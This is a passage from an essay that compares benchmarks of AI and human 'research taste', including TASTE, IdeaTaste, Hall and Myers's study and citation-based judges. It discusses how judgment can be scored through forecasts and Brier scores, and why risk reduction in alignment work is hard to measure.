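The TASTE benchmark instead measures how often a model agrees with a researcher who was confident about which of two safety proposals was better. Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. It agreed only 48% of the time when it used little reasoning, and no other model clearly beat guessing. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues published in August and did not test Opus 5.5.

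*IdeaTaste* defines good taste as proposing what human researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and on average their ideas matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. A proposal that matched no paper could still be a good idea that everyone had missed. To check, human experts reviewed some of the proposals without knowing their source, and those that matched no human paper did worst.

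Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, evaluated the design of a study separately from its question. They showed 19 AI models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder and asked them to propose studies of American politics. Graders, both AI models and doctoral candidates, compared each proposal with a condensed Snyder paper. The graders judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important.

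The 2026 models usually won the comparisons on design but lost those on choice of question. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the design comparisons, while GPT-4 had won 9%. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on choice of question.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the more-cited of two papers as the better one. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and period. Their best model picked the more-cited paper 82.7% of the time, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. The training seems to have added little that a strong general model lacked, since GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without it.

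| Test | What counts as good taste | AI result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Needing less computing time to reach a score | 2.3 (best model) | 1 for the best human attempts |
| Baig and colleagues | Agreeing with a confident researcher | 60% (best model) | 77% for other researchers (estimate) |
| *IdeaTaste* | Proposing what researchers later published | 18% (average) | 100% for the published papers |
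| Hall and Myers, design | Beating a published study's design | 93% (best model) | 50% would be a tie |
| Hall and Myers, question | Beating a published study's question | Below 50% for most models | 50% would be a tie |
| Tong and colleagues | Picking the paper with more citations | 82.7% (best trained model) | 69.7% for the same model before training |

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

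These results suggest, but don't quite show, that AI models already have better tactical taste and worse strategic taste than human experts. That may well be true, but the tests also differ in how clear the right answer is. TasteVal gives the model a numerical score after each experiment. Political science has no similar score for the importance of a question, and the human graders in Hall and Myers's study didn't consistently agree about it.

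Hall and Myers therefore wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful target. But disagreement alone doesn't explain the low scores. If the graders had chosen at random, the models should have won about half the comparisons, but according to the news report none of OpenAI's models got above 50%. The graders probably shared at least a weak preference for Snyder's questions.

Models also seem to get worse at designing experiments when the target is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks, in which the models knew their work would be scored but not how. This roughly halved the measured taste of both models they tried, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They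 did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Among other problems, they misjudged what would count as publishable and were bad at abandoning dead ends. The agents didn't choose the questions, so these were failures of judgment within a project.

*IdeaTaste* suggests the opposite. Its models often arrived at the same problems and motivations as human researchers but rarely at the same concrete approaches. This may be partly because there are far more possible approaches than problems, so two people working on the same problem will often pick different ones. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI models can do everything except find a research direction.

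Together, the tests are evidence that AI models do well when they get a clear score. They are weaker evidence that the models are good at one kind of taste and bad at another. Researchers also get no clear score when they choose alignment problems.

### Checking a judge who can't explain

Wen and colleagues trained their best model only on which idea had won. They also tried training it on written reasoning that had led to the right answer, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 48%. The model had produced that reasoning itself when it did no better than chance, so much of it was probably unsound. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also starts by training models to pick the winning idea, using results from public leaderboards.

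Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found a similar result in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced articles to their question and theory, then asked models and journal editors to predict which of four journal tiers had published each one. In management research, a small model trained only on examples was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of editors and editorial board members and 25% for guessing. The trained models also tended to be more confident when they were right. Training a model to reason first worked less well than training it directly on the examples.

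Tong and colleagues trained their models to reason before choosing, and it worked, so reasoning doesn't always get in the way. But the results show that a judge can learn from examples without ever stating a rule, and that we can still test it fairly. For example, Wen and colleagues call their system a black box, but anyone can check how often it is right.

Checking a judgment is therefore different from asking for an explanation of it, though people on both sides of the dispute over taste tend to conflate the two. A researcher who says she can't explain her choices may be telling the truth, but her judgment should still be checked, which she can allow by giving probabilities for 50 defined results. If her forecasts are good, a funder has a good reason to trust her on questions of that kind without an explanation. Poor forecasts should count against her even if she has an eloquent theory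 of impact.

Researchers can learn what a judge relies on without asking. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their model's accuracy didn't drop noticeably. They also used a language model to generate hundreds of features that might be misleading their model. On average, their model was right 81.3% of the time when such a feature pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the worse one, so it did rely on these features to some extent. A funder could test human reviewers the same way by changing the names on some proposals, which would be more reliable than asking them whether they care about famous names.

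A score is less informative than an explanation in other ways. A researcher can learn from her score that she is overconfident about detectors, but not which of her beliefs about them is wrong. A newcomer can't learn much from somebody else's Brier score. A good record is evidence only about the kind of question it includes, whereas a colleague who has read an argument may be able to say that it won't hold for a new kind of AI system.

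### What nobody can score yet

The main objection to these tests is that they all omit the most important outcome. We can score whether an experiment worked or how many people cited it, but we mostly can't yet score whether a project lowered the risk from advanced AI. Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences for this reason. Some questions about present models are also hard to settle. For example, Baig and colleagues point out that testing a method for detecting deception requires first establishing what a model believes and intends.

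Within a year or two, anyone can check the first step of the hypothetical detector project, whether the detector works on today's models, but the later steps can't be checked until far more capable models exist. Even if every step succeeded, nobody could observe what would have happened without the detector. A researcher could build an excellent record of predicting first steps like this one and have no skill at predicting the later ones. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, her record would justify trusting only the part of her judgment that got feedback.

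Scoring researchers on what we can measure may also lead them to choose problems that suit the measure. Even a perfectly calibrated researcher will average a Brier score of q(1 − q) on projects with probability q of success, which is 0.09 when q is 90% and 0.24 when q is 40%. If a funder scores her only on her own projects, she can improve her record by choosing predictable ones, without judging any better. Scoring everyone on the same list of projects removes this incentive, but not the temptation to choose problems whose results arrive in time to count.

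Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model, which proposes research ideas and is rewarded when the judge prefers them. That is a reasonable way to get ideas that other researchers will cite, but in alignment citations are a poor guide to safety. *TastyBench* uses the speed at which papers gather citations as a stand-in for strategic taste. By the paper's own account, this favours improvements in algorithms and efficiency that others can quickly use. Journal tiers have a similar problem, because a model trained on them learns what a field already rewards. In biology, such a model would probably learn to recommend familiar genes.

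The problem may get worse as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic has built teams of AI agents that work on well-specified alignment problems, partly to free human researchers for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If this succeeds, the choices left to people will increasingly be the hardest to score.

Forecasts can still get closer to the real goal than citations do, for example if a researcher predicts whether her detector will work on the next generation of models. But someone has to say how the project is supposed to reduce risk before anyone can know which forecasts matter. A theory of impact is therefore useful even to a funder who doesn't trust researchers' explanations, because she can use it to decide which predictions to ask for.
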